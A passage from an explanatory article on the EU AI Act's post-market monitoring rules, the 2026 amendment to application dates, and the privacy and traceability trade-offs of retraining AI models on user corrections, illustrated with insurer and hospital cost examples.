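Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on the performance of high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, according to Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*. These data may come from deployers, and corrections could be an important part of them. For example, a hospital that reports 40 missed bleeds gives the manufacturer evidence of a problem, even if the manufacturer is not allowed to train on the scans.

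In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which Articles 14 and 15 apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk by their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

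The amendment didn't postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the article has applied to providers of AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The article's practical effect may be small at first, because providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

The European Union regulation exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the later dates unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to postpone major redesigns, even those that would fix known errors. Routine retraining on corrections may not count as a significant design change, but the regulation doesn't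 give a precise test.

### The case for limits and the cost of repeated errors

Privacy is the strongest reason to restrict training on corrections. An insurance claim can reveal someone's illness, debts or address, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Deleting the original record after training doesn't remove its influence on the model's weights. The customer dealt with the insurer and may never have heard of the company that developed the model.

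Fixed versions also make failures easier to investigate. If a hospital knows which version produced a wrong result, it can rerun the case on that version and compare the result with the manufacturer's tests. If the weights changed every few hours, the manufacturer would have to store every version and record which corrections went into it.

These reasons don't apply equally to every correction. Knowing when the insurer's fiscal year starts is useless to other companies, so it doesn't matter if the developer never learns it. But a mistake in adding up figures could affect thousands of customers, and restrictions on sharing may leave each of them to find and correct it separately.

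At the insurer, reviewers miss 60 wrong groundwater refusals a day, which together cost €3,000, so delaying a fix by a month costs about €90,000. However, the model also makes 9,460 correct decisions a day. If an untested update broke 1% of them and nobody caught the new errors, the damage would be about €4,700 a day. On these figures, releasing the update immediately would be better unless the chance of such damage was above about 63%. A hospital would need much stronger evidence before a release, because a single newly missed bleed could kill a patient.
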